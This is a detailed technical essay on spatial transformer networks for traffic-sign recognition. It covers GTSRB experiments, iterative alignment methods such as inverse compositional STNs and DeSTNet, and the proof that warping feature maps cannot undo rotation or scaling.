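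Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same design usually end with slightly different accuracies. Arcos-García and colleagues report only one run for each cell of the table. Their comparison with earlier methods does give a spread for one network, OneCNN, at 99.11 ± 0.10%. If this spread describes variation between runs, and if their own networks vary about as much, the gap between using no transformers and using three is much larger than that variation. Most of the differences among the networks with transformers are not much larger, so the table is poor evidence for choosing one placement over another.

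The size of the gain also depends on the optimiser. Three transformers add 1.18 percentage points with plain gradient descent but only 0.61 with Adam, mainly because the network without transformers is more accurate when trained with Adam. The 98.31% in the first column is a low starting point. Sermanet and LeCun's single network scored the same in 2011, and OneCNN, presumably without transformers, later did much better.

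Arcos-García and colleagues used GTSRB's 12,630 test images both to pick the best epoch and to report the final score of 99.71%, which probably inflates that score. The 32 runs alone provided 480 scores to choose from. If the number of errors varied between late epochs with a standard deviation of 10 images, the best of ten such epochs would have, on average, about 15 fewer errors than a typical one. The improvement from 99.49% to 99.71% was 28 images. Every network in the table benefited from this kind of choice, so the differences between networks are probably less inflated than the final score.

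### What the module does to a crop

Moodstocks' engineers animated the part of the crop that the first transformer samples. During the first epoch, the sampled area closes in on the sign and the background gradually disappears from the output. When they ran the trained network on successive images of one sign, the transformer's output stayed almost the same even though the sign's size and position varied. Arcos-García and colleagues describe the effect similarly. The pictures are evidence of zooming and re-centring, but they provide little evidence of straightening because neither team reports the angles its transformers predicted.

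Zooming helps partly because of the margins in GTSRB images. The margin is at least 5 pixels on each side, so a 15-pixel sign takes up 60% of the width of its image, while a sign of 50 pixels or more takes up 83%. After the images are resized to 48 pixels, the smaller sign is 29 pixels wide and the larger one is 40. A transformer can remove this difference by sampling the middle 60% of the first image and the middle 83% of the second.

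Cropping the image to the annotated box has the same effect, and IDSIA's team did this in 2011. Arcos-García and colleagues resized the images to 48 by 48 pixels and don't mention cropping. Part of the gain may therefore come from zooming in on the sign, which the annotations make possible without any training. In a car, the box would have to come from a detector, and because that box is less exact, a trained zoom could help more there than on GTSRB.

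The placement results also suggest that straightening signs was not the main benefit. Finnveden and colleagues showed that a transformer on feature maps cannot in general undo a rotation. Yet networks with a single transformer before the second or third layer scored 99.02% to 99.39%, about the same as those with one at the input, at 99.09% to 99.37%. If many of the corrected errors had come from tilted signs, the networks with a transformer at the input should have been clearly more accurate.

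Cadene found something similar with digits. He placed each MNIST digit at a random position in a black picture of 100 by 100 pixels. A small network classified 85.07% of the digits correctly when the pictures were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. He then added a spatial transformer that located the digit and cropped it from the full-size picture. Accuracy rose to 99.10% when the transformer could only shift, and to 99.18% when it could also scale and rotate. Cadene puts the uncertainty at about 0.10 points, so scaling and rotation made no measurable difference. This is unsurprising because he had not rotated the digits.

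Another of Cadene's networks did equally well without a transformer, at 99.15%. It applied the small classifier at every position in the full-size picture and kept the highest score for each class. The transformer was therefore one of two methods that worked for finding an upright object in a large picture.

### What a controlled comparison would need

Measuring what geometric correction adds requires a plain network with about as many parameters and as much computation as the network with transformers, for example one with wider layers. Jaderberg and colleagues matched the number of parameters in their digit experiments and still found an improvement. But they had distorted the digits, so the transformer had more to correct than it does on GTSRB.

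The researcher would also set aside whole tracks from the training data, use them to choose the optimiser and the epoch, and use the test images only once. They would train each network several times, starting from different random weights.

The plain network should also use the simpler alternatives to a transformer, which are crops cut to the annotated box and random shifts and rotations during training. Arcos-García and colleagues say their network has the advantage of needing no such augmentation. That is an advantage, but comparing the two networks without augmentation cannot show that the transformer works better than augmentation.

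Another useful control is a transformer that applies the same transformation to every crop. If a fixed zoom raised accuracy as much as a predicted one, the localisation network would be unnecessary. These controls would not measure robustness to large tilts, which requires distorted test images. Arcos-García and colleagues did not run such a test, but they released the trained model with 99.71% accuracy, so others can test it on distorted crops.

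Some experiments meet some of these conditions. Schmidt and colleagues built a module for moth photographs that adds only about 2% to the number of trainable parameters. They tested it on ordinary images and on artificially rotated and rescaled ones, and averaged accuracy over five runs for at least one classifier. For traffic signs, *DeSTNet* (2018) compares alignment networks that are each followed by the same classifier, so a lower error suggests better alignment.

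### The cost in computing time

Arcos-García and colleagues' network took 212 seconds per training epoch without spatial transformers and 355 seconds with three, 67% longer, on a GTX 1070, a graphics card from 2016. The layer sizes of the three localisation networks account for most of the increase. These networks add about 390 million multiplications per crop to the base network's roughly 765 million. Moodstocks' network with two transformers took about five minutes per epoch on a different card, a Titan X.

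Arcos-García and colleagues report a time of 4.28 per crop for the finished network but give no unit. They probably mean milliseconds, because 355 seconds per training epoch is about 9 milliseconds per image. At 4.28 milliseconds per crop, five signs in one frame would take 21 milliseconds. A car processing 30 frames per second has 33 milliseconds per frame, which would leave only about 12 for the detector if both share such a card. The team gives no time per crop for the network without transformers, so the delay the transformers add in use is unknown.

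The spatial transformer network compares more favourably with the earlier record holders. It is a single network with 14.6 million parameters, and it matched or exceeded their accuracy without augmentation. IDSIA's committee has about 90 million parameters, and a later group of 20 networks, which scored 99.65%, has about 23 million. The smaller size was a significant saving in memory in 2017, whatever the reason for the network's accuracy.

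### Belgian signs and later classifiers

Arcos-García and colleagues also trained their network on a Belgian collection with 62 classes, 4,533 training images and 2,562 test images. It reached 98.87% accuracy at epoch 13, or about 29 errors. An earlier method reached 98.92%, or one fewer error. The team gives no Belgian result for the network without transformers, so how much they contributed to this score is unknown. The collection also puts some different signs into one class, such as the speed limits of 50 and 70, so a network could score 100% without being able to tell these two limits apart.

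Later results with the module have not been consistently better. Wei, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, also tried transformers at different positions in a network. Their best model scored 99.36% on GTSRB, or about 81 errors, more than twice as many as the 2017 network made. The study did not exactly repeat the earlier one, but its result suggests that the rest of the network and its training matter at least as much as the module.

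Researchers still use sign classifiers with spatial transformers in security tests. Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, attacked several networks with shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions. The networks with spatial transformers resisted best, especially when the attack changed the lighting. A spatial transformer moves pixels but does not correct their brightness, so some other feature of these networks may explain the result. The result also doesn't show whether spatial transformers help with tilted signs.

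None of the conventional architectures that Zhao and colleagues trained on TS-1M in 2026 includes a spatial transformer. They range from older convolutional networks such as ResNet to vision transformers, which are unrelated to spatial transformers despite the similar name. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and calculates how much each patch should influence the others, without resampling the image. The benchmark therefore does not measure what a spatial transformer would add to a current classifier.

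## Aligning in several steps, tested on distorted signs

Ordinary GTSRB images give a spatial transformer little to correct, because annotators drew the boxes and few signs seem to lean much. In *Inverse Compositional Spatial Transformer Networks*, Lin and Lucey (2016) therefore distorted the images with software before testing. They compared a single spatial transformer with a network that makes up to four smaller corrections in a row. Their design addresses two weaknesses of the single transformer, which has to predict the whole correction at once and can only use pixels inside the crop.

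### One prediction for the whole error

Suppose a localisation network typically removes 80% of a sign's tilt. A sign tilted by 20 degrees then reaches the classifier tilted by 4 degrees. If the network could process the corrected picture again and remove 80% of the remaining tilt, less than 1 degree would be left.

Lin and Lucey tested this idea on a single photograph. They took samples of 50 by 50 pixels from it, randomly misplaced the corners of each sample, and trained a predictor with one linear layer to output the correction. When the misplacement had a standard deviation of 7.5 pixels, the test error was 9.49 after one pass, 2.88 when they trained the predictor for three passes and 0.25 for six, all with the same number of trainable parameters. At 10 pixels, six passes still left an error of 1.31. The task was easier than reading signs, because it used only one picture and the training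 data included the correct transformation.

### A sign cut off at the edge of the crop

If an 80 sign is 20 pixels wide in the camera frame and the detector's box is the right size but 6 pixels too far to the right, a crop along the box's borders loses the left 30% of the sign, including the left edge of the 8. Without that edge, an 8 looks much like a 3. Even if a spatial transformer predicts the shift perfectly and moves the sign back to the centre, the missing strip stays black, and the classifier could misclassify the sign as a 30.

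Lin and Lucey call this the boundary effect. A wider crop reduces it. The 20% margin that Mishra and colleagues add on each side brings 4 of the 6 missing pixels back inside the crop, so the sign loses only a piece of its rim. But a wider crop also contains more background, which leaves fewer pixels for the sign after resizing.

Placing several ordinary transformers in a row makes the problem worse, because each one works on the previous one's output. If the first zooms in too far and loses the rim, the second can zoom out again, but the area where the rim was stays black. Each later one also interpolates between pixels that are already averages, which blurs the digits a little more.

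### Passing on the parameters instead of the picture

The missing pixels still exist in the original image. Lin and Lucey therefore keep that image and pass only the transformation's parameters from step to step. Each step warps the original with the current transformation and feeds the result to a localisation network, which predicts a further correction Δp. Multiplying the matrices combines the two:

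$$M(p_{\text{new}})=M(\Delta p)\,M(p_{\text{old}})$$

After the last step, the sampler resamples the original image with the final matrix and passes the result to the classifier. The network uses the intermediate images only to predict the corrections, so blur and black edges do not build up.

For the earlier example of a sign turned by 20 degrees and shifted by 0.2, a first step might find 12 degrees and a shift of 0.1, and a second step the rest:

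$$\begin{bmatrix}0.990&-0.139&0.101\\0.139&0.990&-0.014\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0.978&-0.208&0.1\\0.208&0.978&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0.940&-0.342&0.2\\0.342&0.940&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The angles of 12 and 8 degrees add up to 20 degrees. The second matrix also turns the first shift by 8 degrees, which moves it slightly downwards, so the shifts do not simply add up. The −0.014 cancels that movement. Multiplying in the opposite order would change the result by less than a fifth of a pixel in a 48-pixel crop, so the order matters little when the corrections are small.

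The same method works for homographies, which Lin and Lucey used for signs. Multiplying two homographies and dividing every entry of the product by its bottom-right entry gives another homography.

Training also benefits from small corrections. Lin and Lucey write the first entry of each matrix as 1 + p₁, so that p = 0 means no change. Multiplying out the product gives

p₁,new = p₁ + Δp₁ + Δp₁ · p₁ + Δp₂ · p₄

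and the derivative with respect to p₁ is 1 + Δp₁. In the example it is 0.99. The gradient therefore passes back through the product almost unchanged, and a designer can chain many steps without the early ones losing their training signal.

In a car, the original image is the camera frame. Cropping the frame amounts to a shift and a scaling, so the starting matrix can include both. The software then only has to keep the frame, or a large part of it, until the alignment is finished.

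### One predictor, used several times

Lin and Lucey use the same localisation network at every step, whereas four separate networks would need four times as many parameters as one. During training, the software runs backpropagation through all the steps and adds up their gradients for the shared weights. Reuse saves memory but not time, since the network still runs once per step.

The idea comes from a method that Bruce Lucas and Takeo Kanade published in 1981 for aligning an image I with a template T, a reference picture in the desired position. Their method looks for the change Δp that minimises the squared difference in brightness,

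$$\min_{\Delta p}\lVert I(p+\Delta p)-T\rVert^2,\qquad I(p+\Delta p)\approx I(p)+\frac{\partial I}{\partial p}\Delta p$$

where I(p) is the image warped with parameters p. The approximation on the right treats brightness as a straight line. If the brightness along a row rises by 20 units per pixel and the image is 30 units brighter than the template everywhere, the image is off by 1.5 pixels. Real brightness does not follow a straight line for long, so the method warps the image with the new estimate and repeats the calculation.

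In its original form, the method recalculates the slopes ∂I/∂p after each warp. Simon Baker and Iain Matthews later took the slopes from the template instead, which never changes. The correction then follows from the same linear formula in every round,

Δp = R · I(p) + b

with a fixed matrix R and a fixed vector b. This variant is known as inverse compositional because it finds the correction for the template and applies its inverse to the image. Lin and Lucey replaced R and b with a localisation network, which can learn to output the inverse directly.

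Lucas and Kanade's method requires a known template, but a sign classifier cannot select the template for 30 or 80 until it has classified the sign. The recurrent spatial transformer, like the ordinary one, learns from class labels instead.

The useful number of steps depends on the task. *SpaceJAM* (2024), a method for aligning collections of photographs with one another, adopted the recurrent scheme because large transformations are hard to predict in a single step. Five passes were enough, and additional passes helped very little.

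### The test on distorted signs

Lin and Lucey tested on GTSRB with distorted pictures of 36 by 36 pixels. They moved each corner by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 pixels, shifted the whole picture by noise of the same size, and applied the homography that fits the new corners.

This noise shifts the picture much more than it rotates it. The shift of the centre has a standard deviation of 3.9 pixels in each direction, or 11% of the width, while the rotation has a standard deviation of only about 4 degrees. The shifts are large enough for the boundary effect to matter. In a GTSRB image shrunk to 36 pixels, even a large sign has a margin of only about 3 pixels, so the sideways shift alone pushes part of it out of the picture about 40% of the time.

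All the networks had about 200,000 parameters. The numbers of multiplications below follow from their layer sizes and leave out the resampling.

| Network | Test error (%) | Multiplications per crop (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 8.29 | 3.5 |
| One spatial transformer | 6.49 | 7.9 |
| One step, parameters passed on | 5.01 | 7.9 |
| Two recurrent steps | 4.12 | 12.8 |
| Four recurrent steps | 3.18 | 22.8 |

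The clearest comparison is between the networks with error rates of 6.49% and 5.01%, which have identical layers and differ only in whether the final picture comes from the distorted crop or from the original image. Using the original avoided the boundary effect and a second round of interpolation, which reduced the number of misclassified test images by about 190 out of 12,630. Going from one step to four reduced it by about 230 more.

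The experiment is fairer to the plain network than Arcos-García and colleagues' experiment, because every network had about the same number of parameters and trained on randomly distorted images. But the four-step network needs more than six times as many multiplications as the plain one, and a plain network with that much computation might have done better than 8.29%. All five networks are also tiny compared with those of Arcos-García and colleagues, so the results don't show how much a large classifier would gain from alignment.

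Lin and Lucey averaged all aligned test images of each class, and the averages became sharper as the number of steps increased. An average is sharp only if the edges of the signs coincide, so these images are more direct evidence of alignment than the error rates. For stop signs, the network zoomed in until the background outside the octagon had disappeared.

Extra steps seem to help less on images without added distortions. Jiang and colleagues also tested the recurrent transformer on such images, in front of their weak classifier. With the bilinear sampler and 50-pixel pictures, the error fell from 6.29% for a single transformer to 5.68%. That difference may be partly chance, because the same recurrent network had an error of only 5.00% with pictures half as wide, which contain less detail. Their own sampler lowered the recurrent network's error to 4.85%, and to 4.86% with pictures a quarter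 as wide. The smaller pictures let them cut the classifier from 966,000 parameters to 61,000.

### DeSTNet combines all earlier corrections

In the recurrent network, each step adds its own correction and takes no account of what the earlier steps predicted. Roberto Annunziata and two colleagues at the identity-checking company Onfido changed this in *DeSTNet*. Their network uses four separate localisation networks. After each one, a small fusion network f combines its prediction with all the earlier ones:

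$$p_{t+1}=p_t+f(\Delta p'_t,\Delta p'_{t-1},\dots,\Delta p'_1)$$

Here Δp′ is the raw prediction of one localisation network. The formula adds parameters instead of multiplying matrices, which is slightly inexact. For the 12 and 8 degrees in the example, adding the matrix entries would give a rotation of 19.7 degrees instead of 20 and an unwanted 3% change in scale. Later steps can correct such small errors.

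The Onfido team justifies the fusion with a theorem from information theory, which states that extra information cannot on average increase uncertainty:

$$H(\Delta p_t\mid\Delta p'_t,\dots,\Delta p'_1)\le H(\Delta p_t)$$

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The theorem guarantees only that the earlier predictions do not make an ideal predictor worse, so experiments are needed to determine whether they help a trained network.

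In Lin and Lucey's setting, DeSTNet's error was 1.99%. Four separate localisation networks without fusion had an error of 3.15%, almost the same as the recurrent version's 3.18%. Sharing one predictor therefore barely affected the error, even though the separate networks bring the total to about 550,000 parameters. DeSTNet has about 1.2 million, judging by its layer sizes, so its size might explain its lead.

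A harder test gives evidence against that explanation. The team replaced the classifier with a single fully connected layer, which tolerates little misalignment by itself, and raised the noise from 10% to 30% of the picture's width. The table gives the errors in per cent.

| Four steps with | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fusion | 6.86 | 8.92 | 13.72 |
| Fusion by a single layer | 3.60 | 4.65 | 5.25 |
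| DeSTNet's larger fusion network | 3.04 | 3.80 | 3.85 |

A single fusion layer adds few parameters and brings most of the improvement. At 30% noise, DeSTNet makes less than a third as many errors as the network without fusion.

The 10% noise level, or 3.6 pixels, is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, which exceeds it about one time in three, although *DeSTNet* calls it the maximum perturbation. At 30%, the standard deviation of the rotation is about 12 degrees, so the test includes signs that lean as much as a damaged one might.

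The team also tested DeSTNet on real perspective distortion, using photographs of British driving licences, which are flat like signs. They trained five-step networks on 1,000 photographs with marked corners and tested them on 500 others. DeSTNet's advantage was smaller on these real photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the predicted corners matched the true ones, it scored 0.77 and the network without fusion scored 0.72.

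*LPTR-AFLNet* (2025), a system for reading Chinese number plates, replaces the usual localisation network with one that predicts how far each corner of the plate is out of place. The four corners have eight coordinates, just enough to calculate the eight numbers of a homography. The designers chose this method because a network has difficulty predicting those numbers directly.

### Familiar distortions, and one misreading in thirty

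As in the 2015 digit experiments, the training and test distortions come from the same random distribution. The 3.18% error rate is therefore an average over tilts and shifts like those in training, and it does not show how the errors are distributed.

Two networks can have the same average error but very different worst-case accuracy. One network might misread every sign leaning more than 7.5 degrees to the left and no others. At 10% noise, about 3% of the pictures lean that far, so its error is about 3%. Another might misread the same 3% of signs at every angle and read the rest correctly. Over a range of 10 degrees either way, the first network has a worst-case accuracy of zero and the second has 97%. Telling them apart requires searching for the worst distortion of each sign.

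Schmidt and Stober (2024), in *Tilt your Head*, trained networks on unaltered GTSRB images and tested them on signs that were rotated by up to 180 degrees, rescaled and sheared. A plain network classified 32.0% of these signs correctly, and one with a single spatial transformer classified 31.5% correctly. The training images included almost no large rotations, and the transformer did not learn to correct them.

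A version with three inverse compositional steps reached only 2.8% accuracy, close to the 2.3% expected from guessing among 43 classes. This probably reflects failed training rather than the method's ability. Schmidt and Stober also measured the distance between the predicted matrix and the correct one. For the three-step network, it was 23.61 or 23.62 on signs, digits and pictures of clothing. The plain network, which corrects nothing, has similarly constant distances of 23.03 or 23.04. The three-step network therefore seems to have applied nearly the same transformation to every image.

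Their own method needs no localisation network and no distorted training images. It takes a finished classifier, tries 17 evenly spaced rotations of the crop, keeps the most promising ones and does the same for scale and shear. To rate a candidate, it starts from the classifier's raw scores z, using

$$\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

which tends to be high for pictures that resemble the training images. The method favours transformations at which this value has a sharp peak. With a second round of rotation and scaling, it classified 67.1% of the distorted signs correctly.

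That is twice the plain network's accuracy, but one sign in three is still misread. The test is also much harsher than real road conditions. Only one in twelve of its signs leans by 15 degrees or less, so the scores are weak evidence of accuracy at the tilts a car usually encounters. The search is also slow, because it runs the classifier many times for each crop. Schmidt and Stober say this makes it too slow for real-time use in many applications, including video analysis.

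Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, found that searching for a better alignment can also lower accuracy when the image is already upright. They compared nine search methods and about twenty ways of rating candidate alignments. The best ratings measured how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and the best search tried random transformations and then refined the most promising one.

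To protect upright images, Lindner and colleagues added a threshold. The software searches for a transformation only if the original picture looks unusual by the chosen rating, and keeps the transformed picture only if it looks less unusual. Such a check would suit traffic signs, most of which need little correction, but the team tested it on handwritten characters, sketches, photographs and three-dimensional shapes, not on signs.

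## What a spatial transformer cannot undo, and what it should not

Lin and Lucey's network always warps the original picture. Other networks place spatial transformers between the classifier's layers, where they warp feature maps instead. Jaderberg and colleagues, who presented both options in 2015, wrote that the module fits into a convolutional network at any point and that networks containing it learn invariance to shift, scale and rotation. But Finnveden and colleagues proved in 2020 that a transformer between layers cannot in general make a network invariant to rotation or scaling, even if it predicts the sign's angle and size perfectly. The full proof is in Jansson, Maydanskiy and colleagues (2020), *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition*. The researchers claim little mathematical novelty, but several network designers had overlooked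 the point.

### Why turning the feature maps back fails

Let f be the picture of an upright sign, g a transformation such as a 20-degree turn, and Γ the layers in front of the transformer, so that Γ(f) is the stack of feature maps. To undo the turn after these layers, the transformer needs a warp w for which

w(Γ(g f)) = Γ(f)

holds for every picture f.

The only candidate for w is the inverse of g, here a turn of 20 degrees the other way. Each value in a feature map depends on a small patch of the picture around its position. If w turned the maps back by only 15 degrees, a point 100 pixels from the centre would end up almost 9 pixels from its correct position, and its value would come from a different patch. For some pictures, one of the two patches contains a stroke and the other is empty, so the maps would differ.

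The inverse turn puts every value in the right place, but the values themselves are wrong. For a single layer with filter λ, Jansson and colleagues show that

$$g^{-1}\,\Gamma_{\lambda}\,g=\Gamma_{\lambda'},\qquad \lambda'=|\det g|\;g^{-1}\lambda$$

The left side turns the picture, applies the filter and turns the feature map back. This gives the same result as applying a different filter λ′ to the upright picture, namely λ turned the other way. (The determinant of g is the factor by which it changes areas, which is 1 for a rotation.) For a picture turned 90 degrees clockwise, the two filters might be

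$$\lambda=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad\lambda'=\begin{bmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\0&0&0\\1&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The filter λ responds to vertical edges and λ′ to horizontal ones, so after the correction, the map that should show the sign's vertical edges shows its horizontal ones.

Finnveden and colleagues illustrate this limit with a network that has two filters, one for the letter W and one for the letter M. A picture of a W produces a response only in the W filter's feature map. When the picture is turned by 180 degrees, the W looks like an M, so the response appears in the M map instead. Turning both maps back moves the response to the right position, but it stays in the M map. The transformer applies the same warp to every map, so it cannot move a response from one map to another.

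Scaling causes a different problem because it changes how much of the sign a filter covers. A filter 7 pixels wide covers a whole digit 7 pixels wide. When the sign is twice as large, the filter covers only half the digit's width at a time, and shrinking the feature map afterwards does not produce the filter's response to the whole digit.

The correction would work if λ′ and λ were the same filter, but few filters allow this. Scaling changes the area of any finite filter, so it never leaves one unchanged. Shear preserves area, but repeating the same shear would eventually stretch any finite filter far beyond its original outline, so even one shear must change the filter. Only rotations and reflections remain, and only for filters with the matching symmetry. A filter that stays the same at every angle is a pattern of concentric rings, or such a pattern stretched into ellipses. A ring-shaped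 filter responds equally to an edge in any direction, so its response doesn't distinguish a vertical stroke from a horizontal one.

Adding layers does not help, because a feature deep in the network that responded equally to any picture and a copy half the size would be useless for telling signs apart. It would also respond equally after ten halvings, when the picture is a speck on an empty background, so it would give every picture the same response as a blank one.

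Shifts are the exception because convolution is equivariant to them. A transformer between layers can therefore re-centre a sign as well as one at the input can, apart from errors caused by pooling and image borders.

The proof concerns exact equality for all pictures, so small rotations may still be nearly correctable. For example, the response of a filter that measures how fast brightness changes from left to right falls with the cosine of an edge's tilt from vertical, so at 10 degrees it has dropped by less than 2%. The matching filter for horizontal edges, which should not respond at all, reaches 17% of its full response. Later layers may well tolerate an error of this size. At 45 degrees the two filters respond equally, and rotating the maps back no longer gives maps close to those of the upright sign.

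### What happened with rotated digits

Finnveden and colleagues tested the consequences on MNIST digits rotated by random angles of up to 90 degrees in either direction. They also made versions with shifted digits and with rescaled digits. They compared a plain network with four that contained a transformer, all with about 54,000 parameters. They kept the networks small because a strong classifier could have learned to read the rotated digits without alignment. Each figure in the table is an average over ten training runs.

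| Transformer | Remaining spread of angles (degrees) | Error, rotated (%) | Error, shifted (%) | Error, rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.71 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| At the input | 23.2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| After the first layer | 47.2 | 1.32 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| At the input, with a copy of the first layer | 26.8 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| At the input, sharing the first layer | 18.7 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 0.82 |

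The spread is the standard deviation of the digits' angles after the correction. Angles drawn uniformly between −90 and 90 degrees have a standard deviation of 52 degrees, so the transformer placed after the first layer, which left a spread of 47.2 degrees, did little better than no correction. A plot of predicted against actual angles confirms that it hardly turned the digits. It did not learn the angle because turning the feature maps would not have aligned them.

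On shifted digits, the transformer's position in the network hardly mattered, as the proof implies. The remaining spread was 1.16 pixels with the transformer at the input and 1.15 with it after the first layer. *The problems with using STNs to align CNN feature maps* (Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg, 2020), a two-page summary of the work, concludes that a transformer on feature maps works better for selecting part of a picture than for correcting its pose.

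A transformer can raise accuracy on rotated images without undoing the rotation. The transformer after the first layer did this, reducing the error on rotated digits from 1.71% to 1.32%. This difference is several times the variation between training runs, and the two networks had almost the same number of parameters. The team found that this transformer typically shrank its input, on average to 74% of the area, but could not explain why that should help.

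### House numbers, and a remedy

If the transformer is placed deeper in the network, its localisation network works on features such as corners and strokes instead of raw pixels, which may make the sign's pose easier to predict. Finnveden and colleagues looked for a way to keep this advantage without warping feature maps.

Their remedy sends the picture through the first layers twice. On the first pass, the localisation network predicts the transformation from the resulting feature maps. The sampler then warps the original picture, and the warped picture passes through the same layers and the rest of the classifier. Because the two passes share their filters, the design needs no more parameters than a transformer placed between layers. An alternative gives the localisation network its own copy of those layers, which it has to train separately.

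They compared the three designs on photographs of house numbers, using a classifier with eight convolutional layers. The classifier's error was 3.88% without a transformer and 3.81% with a small transformer at the input. The table shows the average error over three runs, in per cent, when the localisation network used features from deeper layers.

| Layers before the prediction | Warps the feature maps | Warps the photograph, copied layers | Warps the photograph, shared layers |
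|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.70 | 3.48 | 3.54 |
| 6 | 3.91 | 3.75 | 3.29 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 3.76 | 3.26 |

After three layers, warping the feature maps did slightly better than the small transformer at the input, so the benefit of better features outweighed the harm. After six or eight layers, it did worse than no transformer at all. The average for the deepest position excludes one run that failed with an error above 99%. The copied layers worked best at a depth of three, probably because deeper localisation networks are hard to train. Only the shared design kept improving with depth. At its lowest error, 3.26%, it misread about 80 fewer numbers than the plain network on the 13,068 test photographs.

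Repeating the alignment, as in Lin and Lucey's network, was not a substitute for better features. A second alignment step left the error practically unchanged at 3.80% when the transformer was at the input, but lowered it from 3.54% to 3.38% with three shared layers.

A third experiment, on images of plankton, separates finding the angle from correcting it. A transformer after the second layer learned to turn an example organism to a standard angle, but its error was 22.3%, compared with 21.5% for a network that used the same two layers to predict the transformation but applied it to the input image. We would expect this difference if a correct angle is of limited use once the image has become feature maps.

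### What this means for sign networks

Finnveden and colleagues list the 2018 journal article by Arcos-García and colleagues among the works that warp feature maps but give no specific reason for doing so. In that traffic-sign network, only the first of the three transformers works on the cropped image. The other two warp feature maps, so they can re-centre a sign but can't exactly undo a rotation or a change of scale.

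The accuracy these transformers add therefore probably comes from zooming or from their extra parameters. This is an inference from the KTH team's tests on digits, house numbers and plankton, which did not include traffic signs. Most signs lean by only a few degrees, and warping feature maps nearly works at such small angles, so the transformers may still straighten signs a little.

Converting such a network to the shared design might bring only a small gain. On photographs of house numbers, a network with one transformer at the input and three between the first layers had an error of 3.61%. When all four transformers warped the photograph instead, with shared layers, the error was 3.49%, or about 16 fewer misread photographs, but training took 1.8 times as long.

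### Why a transformer at the input gives no guarantee

A transformer at the input can straighten a sign, but its design does not ensure that it predicts the right angle. The localisation network is an ordinary network whose predictions depend entirely on weights learned from the training images. Finnveden and colleagues state in a footnote that the predicted pose may be wrong and need not even change consistently as the object turns.

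In the digit experiment, the angles still had a standard deviation of 23.2 degrees after correction, even though the network was trained and tested on the same range of angles. If they followed a bell curve, about a third of the digits would be more than 23 degrees away from the average pose for their class. The classifier misread only about 1% of the digits, so it must have tolerated much of the remaining tilt.

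Angles missing from the training set are a greater risk. A localisation network trained on signs leaning by up to 5 degrees has learned which feature responses go with which small angle. At 40 degrees, other filters respond, and no rule connects the network's output there to its outputs at small angles. It might predict 5 degrees, zero, or a turn in the wrong direction. In Schmidt and Stober's test on heavily distorted signs, a transformer trained on unaltered GTSRB images did no better than a plain network, which fits this explanation.

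A wrong prediction can also distort an image that needed no correction. If an upright 80 sign has a shadow across it and the localisation network treats the shadow's edge as a tilted stroke, the classifier receives a tilted sign. The classifier may misclassify it, because the transformer had already straightened most of the signs it was trained on.

One precaution is to make the identity transformation, which leaves the image unchanged, the default. Finnveden and colleagues had the localisation network predict deviations from the identity and penalised large weights during training, which pulls the predictions towards the identity. Classification improved. Training on artificially rotated signs also helps, because it supplies examples of larger angles. Neither measure guarantees that the prediction is right for a particular sign at a particular angle.

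### Signs that change their meaning when turned

A spatial transformer should not undo every rotation of a traffic sign, even if it could. The German "keep right" sign is a blue disc with a white arrow pointing diagonally down to the right. Turned 90 degrees clockwise, the arrow points down to the left, and the sign looks like "keep left". A classifier that ignores all rotations must give both signs the same label.

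Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculated the least error that such a classifier can have. The orbit of a picture is the set of all pictures that result from turning it. An invariant classifier assigns one label to the whole orbit, so its best choice is the most common label there, and it misreads everything else. For a finite set of pictures this gives

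$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\sum_{\text{orbits }O}\Big(P(O)-\max_y P(O,y)\Big)$$

where P(O) is the share of all pictures that lie in orbit O, and P(O, y) is the share that lie in O and have the true label y.

Suppose that 1,000 test signs include 70 "keep right", 10 "keep left" and 40 "ahead only" signs. The "ahead only" arrow points straight up. Ignoring small differences in how the arrows are drawn, turning it 135 degrees clockwise gives "keep right", and turning it 135 degrees counterclockwise gives "keep left", so all three signs belong to one orbit. The best invariant classifier labels all 120 signs "keep right" and gets 50 of them wrong. Its accuracy on the full test set therefore cannot exceed 95%, however large the network is.

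*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends the bound to calibration, or how closely a classifier's confidence scores match its accuracy. In the example, "keep right" is correct for 70 of the 120 signs, so a calibrated score would be 0.58 for each sign, even when the picture is large and sharp.

The bound applies strictly to signs cut out of their surroundings. Rotating a photograph also rotates the post and the sky, so a rotated photograph of a "keep right" sign differs from a photograph of a real "keep left" sign. The classifier could in principle use the post to tell them apart, but a tight crop often shows too little of it.

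Most traffic signs do not look like a sign of another class when rotated. Wang and colleagues call invariance to a rotation "incorrect" if the rotation changes the label, as a half turn does for 6 and 9, and "correct" if the label stays the same, as it does for 0. They call it "extrinsic" if the rotated image never occurs in the data, which should be true of nearly all upside-down stop signs. Unlike incorrect invariance, extrinsic invariance does not force errors, but they show that it can still do harm.

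Comparing the designs of the 43 GTSRB classes gives the following list of signs that turn into one another.

| Sign | After a rotation | In a mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Keep right | Keep left (90° clockwise) | Keep left |
| Keep left | Keep right (90° anticlockwise) | Keep right |
| Ahead only | Keep right (135° clockwise) or keep left (135° anticlockwise) | Unchanged |
| Turn right ahead | No other class | Turn left ahead |
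| Go straight or right | No other class | Go straight or left |
| Dangerous curve to the right | No other class | Dangerous curve to the left |

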